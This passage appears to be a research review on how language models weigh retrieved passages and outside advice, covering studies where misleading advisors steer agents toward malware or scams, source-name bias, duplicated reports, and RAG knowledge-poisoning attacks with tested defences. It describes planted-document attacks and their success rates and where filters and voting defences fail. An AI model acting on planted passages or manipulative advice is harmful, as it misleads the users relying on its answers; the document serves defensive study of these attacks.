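Wu and colleagues gave the models short scenarios about finance, real estate and medicine, in which one of four characters recommended something and stood to gain one of four amounts. In separate conversations, each model rated how trustworthy the character was, how attractive the incentive was, and how good the recommended option was. The researchers used the rational model to predict the third rating from the first two, and its predictions correlated with the actual ratings at 0.91 for GPT-4o, 0.88 for Llama 3.3-70B, 0.85 for Claude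 3.5 Sonnet and 0.79 for Gemini 2.0 Flash.

Reasoning models did worse, with correlations of about 0.7 for o1 and o3-mini and 0.33 for DeepSeek-R1. The DeepSeek-R1 figure averages two very different results, 0.79 when the model received the advice itself and −0.14 when it was helping a user who had received it. The second case is closer to what a search assistant does.

The agreement nearly disappeared on real advertising. Wu and colleagues took 300 sponsored segments from YouTube videos, removed the brand names, and asked three of the models for the same kinds of ratings. Across 12 combinations of model and prompt, the correlations ranged from −0.01 to 0.19. Adding a sentence that told the model to consider the channel's intentions and incentives raised the correlations to between 0.03 and 0.31, and the improvement was statistically significant in eight of the 12 combinations. The rational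 model generally fitted better for shorter transcripts, so other material in the advertisements may have distracted the language models.

These low correlations mean that a model's opinion of a product did not follow from its own opinions of the channel and the deal, not that the model believed the advertisement. Some of the gap may be reasonable, because a transcript also describes the product, and the rational model leaves that information out. The language models tested are also old by now. But a web page about a supplement is much more like a sponsored video than a four-line vignette.

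### Following advice that the model itself rates as bad

Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, tested six newer models as agents in three tasks. The agent had to find a safe download among websites that included real malware, pick the best of several sales listings without falling for a scam, or choose the one code change in four that fixed a vulnerability. GPT-5 sent the agent a suggestion at every step. The researchers gave GPT-5 the right answer and told it either to help or to mislead, but they told the agent only that the suggestion came from an external advisor.

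Without advice, each model solved between 67 and 74 percent of the tasks on average. Misleading advice lowered the success rate by 40.6 percentage points, and helpful advice raised it by 19.9. Claude Opus 4.8 lost 75 points on the website tasks but only 10 on the code tasks. The figures for single models are rough because there were only four website tasks and ten of each other kind. Models that did well without advice were not reliably better at resisting bad advice.

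The agents could still tell good advice from bad. When the researchers asked them to rate the value of the suggested action from −1 to 1, they gave misleading advice an average of −0.473 and helpful advice an average of 0.537. Robinson and colleagues conclude that the models trusted the advisor naively and didn't evaluate the advice unless asked. Being asked may itself have made the models consider the advice more carefully, which is consistent with that conclusion.

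They then built a "vigilance harness", a program around the model that forces the evaluation. It makes three separate calls. One extracts the action that the advisor wants, another rates that action without seeing the advisor's words, and the last chooses an action as if there were no advisor. The harness converts the rating v into a probability that the advisor is helpful,

P(helpful) = (1 + v)λ / [(1 + v)λ + (1 − v)(1 − λ)],

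where λ is now its running estimate of how useful the advisor is, starting at 0.5. It then moves λ part of the way towards that probability:

new λ = λ + 0.5 × |v| × [P(helpful) − λ].

If the two actions differ, the harness follows the advisor only when λ exceeds τ, an estimate of how often the model succeeds alone.

A typical piece of misleading advice, with v = −0.473, lowers λ to 0.44, and the harness ignores the advisor. A typical piece of helpful advice, with v = 0.537, raises λ to 0.57, but the harness ignores that too if τ is 0.7. In a task with only one decision, the rating would have to be above 0.89 for the advice to make any difference.

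The results fit this arithmetic. The table combines the reported averages to show how much advice changed success rates compared with having no advisor. The warning was a sentence telling the agent that the recommendation could be helpful or manipulative.

| Protection | Misleading advice | Helpful advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | −40.6 points | +19.9 points |
| Warning in the prompt | −22.5 points | +4.3 points |
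| Vigilance harness | −4.2 points | +2.7 points |

The harness removes most of the advisor's influence, good or bad. The paper's abstract describes it as retaining the benefit of positive influence, but on these averages about 17 of the 20 points disappear. That loss is reasonable for a model that already solves most of its tasks, but the harness would suit retrieval less well because a system often searches when the model doesn't know the answer. The agents could also check the advice against the listings or code in front of them, while a model asked about an unfamiliar supplement may have little besides the retrieved passages.

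### Track records

The gap between recognising a cue and using it is clearest in *What Counts as Evidence?* (Zhang, Jiang and Lu, 2026), which tested 13 models on 500 invented scenarios. In one test, two sources disagree about a fact. One source was right in seven of its eight earlier reports, and the other in four of eight. The researchers swap the two histories, changing nothing else. In a separate request, they ask the model which source has the better record.

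If we take the records at face value, the better source has a likelihood ratio of 7 and the other a ratio of 1. A reader with no other information should therefore side with the better source and change its answer after the swap. The table gives results for five of the models on the 300 most tightly controlled scenarios. The last three columns show how far each change shifted the model's choices, in percentage points.

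| Model | Identified the better source | Swapping the histories | Independence, combined test | Independence, simpler test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100.0 | 0.7 | 42.3 |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 73.0 | 18.3 | 35.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8% | 33.0 | 55.0 | 27.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6.3 | 70.2 | 75.0 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0.0 | 0.4 | 20.0 |

All five models nearly always identified the source with the better record. Swapping the sources' records changed GPT-6 Sol's choice every time but never changed Qwen3.8-27B's. Failure to identify the better record can't explain this. With a related model, Qwen3.5-27B, the effect of the swap stayed at 0.7 points even in scenarios where the model correctly identified the better source both times.

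GPT-6 Sol barely responded to independence in the combined test, which varied track records, evidence quality and independence together. But track records alone shifted its choices by 94.3 points in this test, so independence could have shifted them by 5.7 points at most. In the simpler test, where two speakers passed on either the same observation or two separate ones, independence made a difference of 42.3 points. GPT-6 Sol does respond to shared origins, but it gives them almost no weight when track records favor one side. GPT-5.4 shows nearly the opposite pattern.

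An ordinary accuracy test could miss this, because all five models were right at least 96 percent of the time when Zhang and colleagues added a trusted record that settled the question.

The researchers also tried to close the gap on three other Qwen models. Restating the relevant facts in plain prose raised the effect of swapping histories from 1.0 to 25.6 points for Qwen3.5-27B, and from 4.6 to 13.6 points for Qwen3.6-27B. Organising the same facts as a ledger added little, but including a general rule for weighing evidence along with the ledger raised the effect to about 65 points in both models. For the smaller Qwen3.5-9B, the effect never exceeded 0.6 points. So some models will use a track record if given instructions for weighing it, although RAG prompts seldom contain one.

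Retrieved passages often name their source. Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026), in *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, showed 12 models identical content under different source names, and found that several models, especially the larger ones, consistently preferred some names. They also used 3,855 news events for which the site AllSides had collected one article each from the left, the centre and the right. Most of the models favoured left-leaning and centrist outlets, and swapping the labels noticeably changed which articles they chose. Telling the models not to favour any source did little, and sometimes made the preference stronger.

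Preferring a reputable source can be reasonable, since reputation is a rough guide to reliability. Some of the preferences also varied sensibly by subject. Models chose the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96 percent of the time for medical papers and 19 percent of the time for computer vision papers. Other preferences depended on how the name was written. GPT-4.1-Nano preferred Associated Press Fact Check in 80 percent of comparisons when given the organisation's name, but in only 53 percent when given its X handle. Khan and colleagues warn that attackers could exploit such preferences by impersonating a trusted brand. Trusting a name is also different from being alert to a source's motives, because an advertisement in a respected newspaper appears under the newspaper's name too.

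### Copies and shared trials

*Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (Krishna, Harit and colleagues, 2026) tested a harder case than plain copying, in which two different medical papers come from one clinical trial. GPT-5.5 read the main report of a migraine drug trial. When the researchers asked which of two further papers came from a separate trial, it chose correctly in all ten calls. But when they asked it to combine the evidence, it marked a later analysis of the original trial as independent corroboration in all five calls. The same happened with an asthma drug and a kidney treatment.

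Telling GPT-5.5 to group papers by trial reduced the error from four in five calls to none on each of two further topics, and the model still gave weight to the trials that were separate. Five topics is a small sample, and repeating a call shows only that the model is consistent. Four smaller models gave mixed results, partly because many of their answers did not follow the required format.

Telling a model that sources share an origin can also make it discount them too much. Metales and colleagues showed four models false claims about invented people, supported by either one news report or three identical reports from different outlets. In another condition, they added a note saying that the three reports were reprints of a single wire story. The table shows how often each model accepted the false claim.

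| Model | One report | Three copies | Three copies with the note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 6% | 71% | 74% |
| phi4 14B | 21% | 90% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 0% |

The two small models treated copies as confirmation and did not respond significantly to the note. Gemini 2.5 Pro overcorrected, though it appears to be the most vigilant. Three copies of one story provide no more evidence than the story alone, so its acceptance rate should have returned to about 64 percent, but it fell to zero. Since the models accepted true claims about invented people at nearly the same rates, the note would have made Gemini 2.5 Pro reject those as well.

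The newest models can discount dependent sources by the right amount when the prompt gives them every number they need. Shao and colleagues gave models six reports from two sources, along with the reliability of each report and the correlation between reports from the same source. At a correlation of 0.3, where three agreeing reports from the same source are worth 1.70 independent ones, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol both gave them a weight of 1.70. Claude Haiku 5.5 gave three exact copies a weight of 2.9, nearly as much as three independent reports. GPT-6 Luna gave too much weight to the starting probability.

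An instruction to count each source once therefore affected the models differently. It made Opus and Sol less accurate when reports from the same source were independent, because they followed it and ignored good evidence. It made Haiku more accurate when the reports were exact copies. The designer of a search system would have to test the instruction on each model, and seldom knows how strongly the errors of two web pages are correlated.

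### One-sided evidence and the model's own search

Selected evidence can also mislead a model when every source is honest and every report is separate. Cisneros-Velarde (2026), in *Can One-sided Arguments Lead to Response Change in Large Language Models?*, put 30 disputed political, historical and religious questions to five models, with and without three to seven one-sentence arguments for one side. When a plain paragraph of arguments preceded a yes-or-no question, gpt-oss-120b took the argued side on 60 percent of questions, up from 13 percent. Llama 3.3 70B went from 10 to 43 percent, and Mistral 7B from 0 to 10. Arguments taken from other questions had much less effect, which suggests that the models were responding to the content rather than simply agreeing with the user.

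Changing one's mind after a good argument is reasonable if the argument is new, but these controversies were well known, and the models' training data probably included many of the arguments. For each question, the study used a list of arguments for only one side. Running each question again with a list for the other side would show whether a model simply follows whichever list it gets.

*Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026) varies how evidence is selected. The researchers built artificial worlds where they could check what the evidence supported, then compared true fragments that a scoring program had picked to promote a target claim with relevant fragments drawn at random. Models responded in similar patterns to misleading narratives and to narratives that the evidence supported. The setup is close to selective disclosure, with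 the scoring program in place of the interested author.

None of these studies directly tests whether a model corrects for selection by its own retriever. Xiao and Yu come nearest. They found that their agents' answers depended on the order of the search results, but didn't test whether a model would allow for the ranking after learning how it worked. *Search Shapes Conclusions* includes a correction for selection, but an auditor, not the model, calculates it from logged probabilities.

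A direct test would keep the passages fixed and change only the description of how they were selected. Using the numbers from the best-of-N example, a model that corrects for selection would be almost certain of a claim after reading five random pages that assert it, but would barely change its estimate if a search had picked the same five from a thousand. Shao and colleagues' results suggest that the strongest models could make this correction if the prompt stated the relevant probabilities. In a harder version, the prompt would say only that the passages are the top five search results, which is usually all the information a model has about their selection.

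## How should a reader update when it does not know how a passage was chosen?

If a model has no information about how its passages were chosen except that they ranked highest in a search, it can't calculate the selection ratio, which depends on the selection rule. It can average over the possible rules or guard against the worst of them. If it also has information that somebody is arguing for the claim, it can take into account what evidence that person should have been able to show.

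### A mixture of honest and strategic authors

Suppose that a share t of the authors whose pages the search returns are honest and right with probability r. The rest say that the supplement works whether or not it does. A passage saying that it works then has a likelihood ratio of

[tr + (1 − t)] / [t(1 − r) + (1 − t)].

The table uses r = 0.8. The last column multiplies the ratio for five favourable passages by five separate authors.

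| Strategic share of retrieved authors | Ratio of one favourable passage | Probability that it works, from even odds | Ratio of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 0.80 | 1,024 |
| 1% | 3.86 | 0.79 | 852 |
| 10% | 2.93 | 0.75 | 215 |
| 50% | 1.5 | 0.60 | 7.6 |
| 90% | 1.07 | 0.52 | 1.4 |

A favourable passage is only slightly weaker evidence for the supplement when a few authors are strategic, and it is still some evidence when half of them are. An unfavourable passage keeps its ratio of 4 against the supplement, because these strategic authors never write one. One favourable and one unfavourable passage therefore no longer cancel out. When half the authors are strategic, the pair lowers the probability from 0.5 to 0.27.

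The relevant share is the one among retrieved documents, which can differ greatly from the share in the corpus. If sellers write 1 percent of the pages on a subject, but each of their pages is eleven times as likely to reach the reader as other pages are, their pages make up 10 percent of what it reads. In Zou and colleagues' attack on Natural Questions, using the planted share of the corpus would give a ratio of 4.00, while using the planted share of the top results, 96 percent, gives 1.02.

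A reader seldom knows t. For a single passage it can use its average guess, because the numerator and denominator of the likelihood ratio are both linear in t. For several passages, multiplying ratios based on that average gives the wrong answer. Suppose the reader thinks it equally likely that 1 percent of the retrieved authors are strategic or that all of them are. One favourable passage has a ratio of 1.49, but five have a joint ratio of only 1.33, whereas multiplying would give about 7. Even if the authors have never heard of one another, their passages are dependent for this reader, because each one that agrees makes it more likely that all the authors are strategic.

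### Agreement that is too good

Five passages by one author strengthen the case even less, partly because they may repeat a single finding. Also, an honest author reporting five separate findings would probably have included some unfavourable ones, so perfect agreement starts to suggest that the author isn't honest.

An earlier calculation gave a ratio of 32 for five favourable passages, assuming a 1 percent chance that somebody filled all the places. The table extends that calculation to other numbers of passages. In the middle column, each author has a separate 1 percent chance of being strategic.

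| Favourable passages, none against | Separate authors | One author may have written all of them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.86 | 3.86 |
| 2 | 14.9 | 13.0 |
| 4 | 221 | 35.9 |
| 5 | 852 | 32.4 |
| 10 | 726,000 | 11.6 |
| 20 | 527 billion | 2.1 |

In the last column, the evidence is strongest at four passages and then weakens. Even if the supplement worked, twenty honest sources that are each right 80 percent of the time would all say so only about once in 90 cases, which is hardly more likely than a planted set.

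*Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) analyses this effect for measurements that share a rare hidden fault. In one example, a Roman pot found in Britain may have been made there or in Italy. A test for a trace element is wrong 30 percent of the time, but 1 percent of pots contain so much of the element that the test is positive 90 percent of the time wherever the pot was made. Five positive results in a row raise the probability of a British origin to about 95 percent, but further positives lower it towards 50 percent.

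Gunn and colleagues also applied the calculation to police line-ups. If one line-up in a hundred is so biased that witnesses pick the suspect regardless of guilt, no number of unanimous witnesses can establish guilt with 95 percent certainty. If the rate is one in ten thousand, ten unanimous witnesses are weaker evidence than three. They connect this with a rule of ancient Jewish law that required a court to acquit a defendant it had unanimously condemned to death.

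The probability falls because the hidden fault makes the results uninformative. Gunn and colleagues point out that if the faulty test still gave a little information, enough results would eventually raise the probability again.

A dissenting passage can therefore strengthen the case. In the supplement example, four passages in favour and one against have a ratio of 4 × 4 × 4 = 64, twice that of five in favour, because someone who had planted all five would not have included one against. This advantage disappears once planters learn to include a dissenting passage, so a reader shouldn't treat a lone dissenter as proof of honesty.

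### When a likelihood ratio isn't enough

The mixture is a case of a more general rule. In Noor and Yang (2026), in *Belief Updating without Complete Trust*, the reader has been told how a source produces its messages but gives this description only a probability τ, called trust. It uses

P(message | state) = τ × P(message | state, as described) + (1 − τ) × P(message | state, alternative).

In one of their examples, a sender poses as truthful but always sends the favourable message, which gives the formula above with τ = t.

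Noor and Yang distinguish readers with complete trust, who need only the likelihood ratio, from readers with incomplete trust, who also react to how rare a message is. If a message becomes ten times rarer in every state, the ratio stays the same, and so does the conclusion of a reader with complete trust. In Noor and Yang's example, a text message asking for money suggests that a relative is in trouble if the relative sent it, but suggests a scam if an acquaintance did, because acquaintances so rarely ask.

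This matters for search because planted pages fit the question unusually well. Suppose that an honest source addresses the reader's exact question only one time in ten, and is right 80 percent of the time when it does. Its favourable answer has a probability of 0.08 if the supplement works and 0.02 if it doesn't, so the ratio is still 4. But if 10 percent of retrieved authors are sellers who always supply the answer, the ratio falls to

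(0.9 × 0.08 + 0.1) / (0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1) = 1.46,

compared with 2.93 for a source that always addresses the question. A passage that answers an odd question almost word for word deserves less trust than its source's record suggests.

In the basic version of the theory, a reader's trust in a source doesn't depend on what the source claims about itself. Noor and Yang acknowledge that this assumption can fail, because the source's description of itself is also a message. Someone who invents a trial can claim any accuracy for it, and a reader should probably trust a trial less when its claimed accuracy is unusually high.

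### Preparing for the worst selection rule

Averaging requires a probability for each way the passage might have reached the reader. Van Ommen and colleagues avoid needing these probabilities by treating the update as a game. A quizmaster picks a true message to make the contestant's forecast as bad as possible, and the contestant picks the forecast with the lowest worst-case penalty.

In the Monty Hall problem, suppose that the penalty is −ln of the probability the contestant gave to the door that hides the car. The contestant puts probability x on the original door and 1 − x on the other closed door, whichever one the host opens. The car is behind the original door one time in three, and the host can't change that, so the average penalty is

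−(1/3) ln x − (2/3) ln(1 − x)

however he chooses. It is lowest at x = 1/3, where it equals 0.64, against 0.69 for the naive answer of 1/2. A contestant who instead trusts a guess about the host can do much worse. Someone sure that he opens door 3 whenever possible will put no probability on door 1 when he opens door 2, and will suffer an infinite penalty if the guess was wrong and the car is there.

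For this penalty, the best forecast usually gives each possibility the same probability after every message that includes it. In the die example, a 3 has probability 1/6 after either announcement, and the reader doesn't have to assume that the speaker tossed a coin to choose between them.

The answer can depend on how mistakes are penalized. Van Ommen and colleagues modify the Monty Hall problem by splitting one of the unchosen doors into two halves, each with a 1/6 chance of hiding the car. The host opens either the whole unchosen door or both halves. Under a logarithmic penalty, the contestant's original door gets probability 1/3 in both cases. Under a squared-error penalty, it gets 0.38 if the host opens the halves and 0.28 if he opens the whole door. A cautious reader would therefore need to know what its probabilities will be used for.

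For search results, the larger difficulty is that preparing for the worst case can stop the reader from learning anything. Suppose, as before, that each page asserts the claim half the time if it is true and one time in a hundred if it is false, and that the system shows one of five such pages. If the claim is true, all five pages assert it 3 percent of the time. If it is false, at least one does so 5 percent of the time. A malicious selector could therefore show the reader a supporting page 4 percent of the time in both cases, so that seeing one would not be evidence either way. With five or more pages on the subject, a reader who prepares for this selector never moves from its starting probability.

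But such a selector would have to hide supporting pages most of the time when the claim was true, which neither a seller nor an ordinary retriever would do. Van Ommen and colleagues agree that few senders aim to be as uninformative as possible, but they defend the method because its guarantee holds when nothing is known about the sender. In simple problems such as Monty Hall, the method also gives the same answer as a prior that a Bayesian might choose anyway.

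A reader can also consider every possible selection rule and report a range of probabilities. *Updating beliefs with incomplete observations* develops this approach, in which a reader prefers one action to another only if it is better under every probability that remains possible. In Monty Hall, the probability that the prize is behind the original door is between 0 and 1/2, depending on how the host chooses which door to open. Switching is therefore never worse, and the contestant can decide without settling on one probability. The decision is harder in the supplement example. From even odds, one supporting page leaves a range from 0.39 to almost 1 when there are five pages on the subject, and from 0.01 to almost 1 when there are ten. The method allows a reader to remain undecided, which will usually happen when the corpus is large and the reader has no information about the search.

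### A case weaker than it should have been

A reader who knows what the selector wants can rule out many of the ways a passage might have been chosen. A 2019 post on Econlib recommends judging any article sent in support of a claim much as one would judge a clever arguer's case, by lowering confidence in the claim if the evidence is weaker than expected.

Psychologists call this the weak evidence effect. In *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect*, Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins (2021) attribute it to the listener's beliefs about the speaker. They tested this explanation with a game in which a judge has to decide whether the average length of five hidden sticks, each between 1 and 9 inches long, is above or below 5 inches. Two contestants can see the sticks, and each may reveal one. One contestant wins if the judge says "longer", and the other wins if the judge says "shorter".

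Suppose the contestant arguing for "longer" reveals a 6-inch stick. Taken at face value, the stick is slight evidence for "longer". But if this contestant always shows the longest stick, none of the others can be longer than 6 inches. The table gives the probability of "longer" when all whole-inch lengths are equally likely. The starting probability is 0.47, which is below a half because the average can be exactly 5 inches.

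| Stick revealed | If the contestant picked it at random | If it is the longest |
|---|---|---|
| 6 inches | 0.54 | 0.03 |
| 7 inches | 0.61 | 0.20 |
| 8 inches | 0.68 | 0.47 |
| 9 inches | 0.74 | 0.69 |

Even an 8-inch stick leaves a judge who expects the longest stick where it began.

Before judging, the 723 participants predicted which stick a contestant would show. About two-thirds expected the strongest one. After seeing weak evidence, such as the 6-inch stick, these people gave the contestant's side an average of 34.7 on a scale where 50 is neutral. The others averaged 50.1. So weak evidence counted against the contestant's side only among people who expected the speaker to use the best evidence, and by much less than the table implies. Barnett and colleagues didn't assign people their expectations, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

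A supplement maker's page can lower a reader's confidence in the product in the same way. Suppose 60 percent of makers with a working supplement have a successful human trial to cite, compared with 10 percent of makers with a useless one, and those without a trial cite a laboratory study. A page that cites only a laboratory study then has a likelihood ratio of 0.4/0.9, or 0.44, and lowers the probability that the supplement works from 0.5 to 0.31.

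That conclusion holds only if the model has read the whole page. A search system passes on chunks, so even though the author has made the best case available, the trial may be in a chunk that the model didn't receive. If the chunk it reads would have mentioned an existing trial only half the time, the ratio rises to 0.7/0.95 and the probability to 0.42.

Several commenters on the Econlib post doubted that advocates make their best case. One argued that on social media people mostly write to show which side they are on. Another feared that the rule would make brilliant people the least persuasive, since everyone expects so much of them, and would rather think less of the person than doubt the claim. A poor argument from an able advocate is probably some evidence about both the advocate and the claim.

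The first of these commenters also noticed that "expected" is ambiguous. A study can be weaker than a typical study in favour of a claim and still raise the claim's probability, if the reader had expected no favourable study at all. The right comparison is with everything the reader might have received, including nothing.

### The price of distrust

A reader should give some weight even to a source with a motive, such as the clever arguer in *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, because a convincing case built from true facts is usually harder to make for a false claim than for a true one.

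The mixture formula treats a favourable claim as something any strategic author can produce. This is right for a bare assertion, but a registered trial with a good result is harder to come by. Suppose that sellers can point to one for 90 percent of working supplements and 30 percent of useless ones. With half the retrieved authors strategic and r = 0.8 for the rest, the ratio becomes

(0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 3.4,

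instead of 1.5. How much to discount a motivated author depends on how easily that author could have written the same thing if it were false, and on whether the reader can check that the trial exists.

A reader that discounts every passage loses a lot of useful information. Starting from even odds, it is right half the time if it ignores its passages. If it instead believes a single passage, it is right 65 percent of the time, even when half the retrieved authors always say yes. A filter also has to be very accurate to be worth using when falsehoods are rare. If 95 of 100 passages are true, a filter that removes 80 percent of the false ones and 10 percent of the true ones will remove 4 falsehoods and about 10 truths. Using it helps only if believing a falsehood does more than twice as much harm as missing a truth, which may well be so for medical advice but probably isn't for restaurant opening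 hours.

Distrust can also protect existing beliefs. Suppose a reader is 90 percent sure that the supplement works and thinks a source is equally likely to be honest, with r = 0.8, or guessing at random. A favourable passage raises its trust in the source from 0.5 to 0.60, and an unfavourable one lowers it to 0.34. The reader is applying Bayes' rule correctly given its suspicion, but if the source is in fact honest, the reader's confidence that the supplement works will on average rise from 0.900 to 0.914. Noor and Yang prove that strong beliefs reinforce themselves in this way when a source is more accurate than the alternative the reader suspects. A model that tests passages against its memory runs this risk whenever it is too suspicious.

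Scepticism can sometimes reduce the harm from false passages without a detectable loss of accuracy otherwise. *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) added one sentence to the prompts of groups of debating agents, warning that the extra information they received might be unreliable. When all the agents had read a false passage, the warning improved accuracy in eight of nine combinations of model and task, by up to 18 percentage points when they voted and 28 when they had to reach consensus. When the passage was true or there was none, the changes ranged from a loss of 6 points to a gain of 3, and none was statistically distinguishable from zero.

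A loss of 6 points would matter if it were real, so this result doesn't show that the warning is harmless. In Robinson and colleagues' tests, a similar warning removed most of the benefit of good advice. Their advisor knew the right answer, so an agent that doubted the advisor could do much worse. The harm from a warning probably depends on how much the model needs the information.

### An honest speaker who is easy to predict

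Each of these calculations considers a few ways the passage could have been chosen. In *Thinking About Filtered Evidence Is (Very!) Hard* (2020), Abram Demski argues that a listener who considers more possibilities may be unable to do the calculation, even if the speaker is honest and the listener can predict everything the speaker will say.

Demski's proof sketch shows that no listener can have all four of the following properties. For every program that prints a list of statements, the listener gives some probability to the speaker following that program. The listener is certain that whatever the speaker says is true. It never gives a statement and its negation probabilities that add up to more than 1. A computer could calculate all its probabilities.

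Suppose the speaker recites theorems of arithmetic in the order a simple program finds them. The listener can run the same program, so it can predict each theorem. After enough correct predictions, it is, say, 90 percent sure that the speaker is following the program. It must then be at least 90 percent sure of each theorem, because the speaker will get to it eventually and speaks only the truth. For the same reason, it can give a probability of at most 10 percent to any statement that arithmetic disproves. Anyone who could calculate the listener's probabilities could therefore separate the provable statements from the disprovable ones by checking which have probabilities above 50 percent. Logicians have proved that no program can do this for every such statement.

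An orthodox Bayesian can reply that Bayes' rule remains the standard and that real reasoners approximate it, since no real computer could ever reason perfectly over so many hypotheses. This is a fair defence of the standard, but it does not address why the result is surprising. A computer could predict this speaker and hold beliefs that avoid outright contradiction, but it could not draw every conclusion that the speaker's honesty implies.

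The problem remains even if the listener slightly doubts the speaker. If the listener gives each statement a probability of at least 0.8 once the speaker has made it, every theorem still gets at least 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, and the same check works. The listener can avoid the problem by considering fewer kinds of speaker. That is why the mixture of honest and strategic authors is easy to calculate, but it will mislead a reader who meets a kind of author it left out. The supplement case has a finite corpus and a yes-or-no question, so Demski's result doesn't rule out any of the methods above. It does mean that no program can apply the ideal correction to every conceivable speaker.

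*The impossibility of rationally analyzing partisan news*, a reply to Demski, describes a more everyday problem. Two camps of news sources contradict each other, and a reader doesn't know which is reliable. If the reader believes either camp, its sources look reliable and the other camp's look unreliable. A commenter asked for a precise statement and a proof, and the problem seems to be more a lack of information than a failure of Bayes' rule. Suppose one camp is right 90 percent of the time, the other is wrong whenever the first is right, and the reader has no way to tell which is which. Then the correct probability for every disputed claim is 0.5, however many articles the reader reads.

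The same commenter suggested solving this by reading the law or court ruling that the articles describe. Suppose one such document settles one dispute. The camp it supports now has a 90 percent chance of being the reliable one, and the probability that each of its claims in the other disputes is true rises from 50 to 82 percent.

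## Which defences against planted documents have been tested, and how well do they work?

Every defence against planted documents relies on a weaker assumption than reliability weighting does. Filters work if planted text looks unusual, voting works if honest passages outnumber planted ones, and limits on sources work if attackers can't publish where the system searches. Researchers have mostly tested these defences on texts like those in Zou and colleagues' attack.

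### Filters for text that fits the question too well

A text written to match one question and supply one answer tends to repeat the words of both. Edemacu, Shashidhar and colleagues (2025), in *Defending Against Knowledge Poisoning Attacks During Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, turned this into a score. A small language model answers the question from each passage alone, and the filter, FilterRAG, then calculates

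density = (occurrences of words close in meaning to the question or that answer) / (number of different words in the passage).

The defence discards passages that score 0.2 or more. For example, it would discard a passage with 60 different words in which matching words occur 15 times, because the score is 15/60, or 0.25. An honest page of frequently asked questions could easily score as high, because it repeats the question and answers it in a sentence.

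The table shows the results with GPT-4 on 100 questions from each set.

| Question set | Attack success, no filter | Attack success, filter | Accuracy, nothing planted | Accuracy, planted text and filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 90% | 9% | 91% | 87% |
| MS MARCO | 82% | 9% | 85% | 84% |
| Natural Questions | 87% | 3% | 83% | 82% |

The 9 percent on HotpotQA is the same as the rate with nothing planted, which is above zero because the measure counts any answer that contains the attacker's words. With LLaMA-3 as the answering model, the filter left accuracy 10 to 16 points below that of a system with nothing planted.

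The test was easy in one important way, because every search returned two planted passages and two clean ones, and the filter had to keep two. The results also depended heavily on the threshold. On MS MARCO, lowering it to 0.1 cut attack success to 5 percent but also cut accuracy to 62 percent, while raising it to 0.3 increased attack success to 20 percent.

*TRIS* (Bin Munir, Ononto and colleagues, 2026) combines an overlap check with a similarity check and a memory check. The similarity check groups similar passages, using a different embedding model from the retriever's, and keeps the largest group. The memory check asks a language model to answer from memory and drops passages that clearly contradict its answer. By default, the memory check runs only when the other two disagree.

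In the test, five texts were planted per question and GPT-3.5-turbo read 50 passages. Without a defence, the attack succeeded on 67 percent of questions from Natural Questions, 87 percent from HotpotQA and 64 percent from MS MARCO, so reading 50 passages gave little protection. With all three checks in place, these rates fell to 3, 14 and 4 percent. Accuracy recovered to within 2 points of the unattacked system on Natural Questions and 6 on MS MARCO, but stayed 16 points lower on HotpotQA. HotpotQA questions require facts from several pages, and the memory check discarded some of those pages.

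### Answering from each passage separately

In ordinary RAG, a planted passage sits in the same prompt as the honest ones and can include instructions to distrust them. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduces RobustRAG, which prevents this by having the model answer from each passage separately and then combining the answers. One planted passage can then corrupt only one of those separate answers.

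For multiple-choice questions, the system can take a vote among the passages. Suppose it reads ten, of which at most three are planted. The right answer must win if it leads every other answer by more than three votes among the honest passages, because the attacker can add at most three votes to a rival and can't take any away.

| Honest votes for the right answer | Honest votes for the attacker's answer | Honest passages with no answer | Most votes the attacker's answer can get | Must the right answer win? |
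|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0 | 0 | 3 | Yes |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 4 | Yes |
| 5 | 2 | 0 | 5 | No, it could tie |
| 3 | 0 | 4 | 3 | No, it could tie |

If six of the ten retrieved passages are planted, the attacker's answer wins the vote however good the other four are. Zou and colleagues' planted texts filled nearly all of the top five places, so no vote among those passages could have produced the correct answer.

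Voting is harder when answers are free text, because the same answer can be worded differently, as in "Mount Everest" and "Everest is the highest". One version of RobustRAG extracts keywords from the separate answers, keeps those that occur often enough, and has the model answer from the keywords alone. With ten usable answers, the default setting keeps a keyword only if it occurs in at least two of them. With five, one is enough, so a single planted passage can add its own keywords. Another version has the model read each passage separately and adds up the probabilities it gives each possible next word.

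For each question, the keyword method can be used to calculate whether any possible planted passage could change a right answer into a wrong one. On RealtimeQA, a set of questions about news events, Mistral-7B with this method answered 71 percent correctly with no planted passages. When one passage in ten was planted, 38 percent of the questions were guaranteed to keep their correct answers. The figures for Natural Questions were 61 and 26 percent. When five in ten were planted, the guarantee covered no questions.

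Actual attacks did less damage than these floors allow. Against false passages like those of Zou and colleagues, the keyword method reduced attack success from 80 to 15 percent on RealtimeQA and from 37 to 12 percent on Natural Questions. Xiang and colleagues report little loss of accuracy on short unattacked questions but a larger loss on biographies, whose scores fell from 78 to 65 out of 100. Answering questions took 1.2 to 3.7 times as long with the defence.

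*RAGuard* (2026) describes a system that looks for passages that change the answer. It answers once from all the passages, then again with each one removed in turn. If several planted passages agree, removing one may not change the answer. The paper names testing against Zou and colleagues' attack as the most important next step.

### The largest group that agrees

*ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) uses the separate answers to choose passages instead of combining the answers directly. A second model checks every pair of answers for contradictions. The system then finds the largest group of passages whose answers don't contradict one another, breaking ties in favour of higher-ranked passages, and puts only that group in the final prompt.

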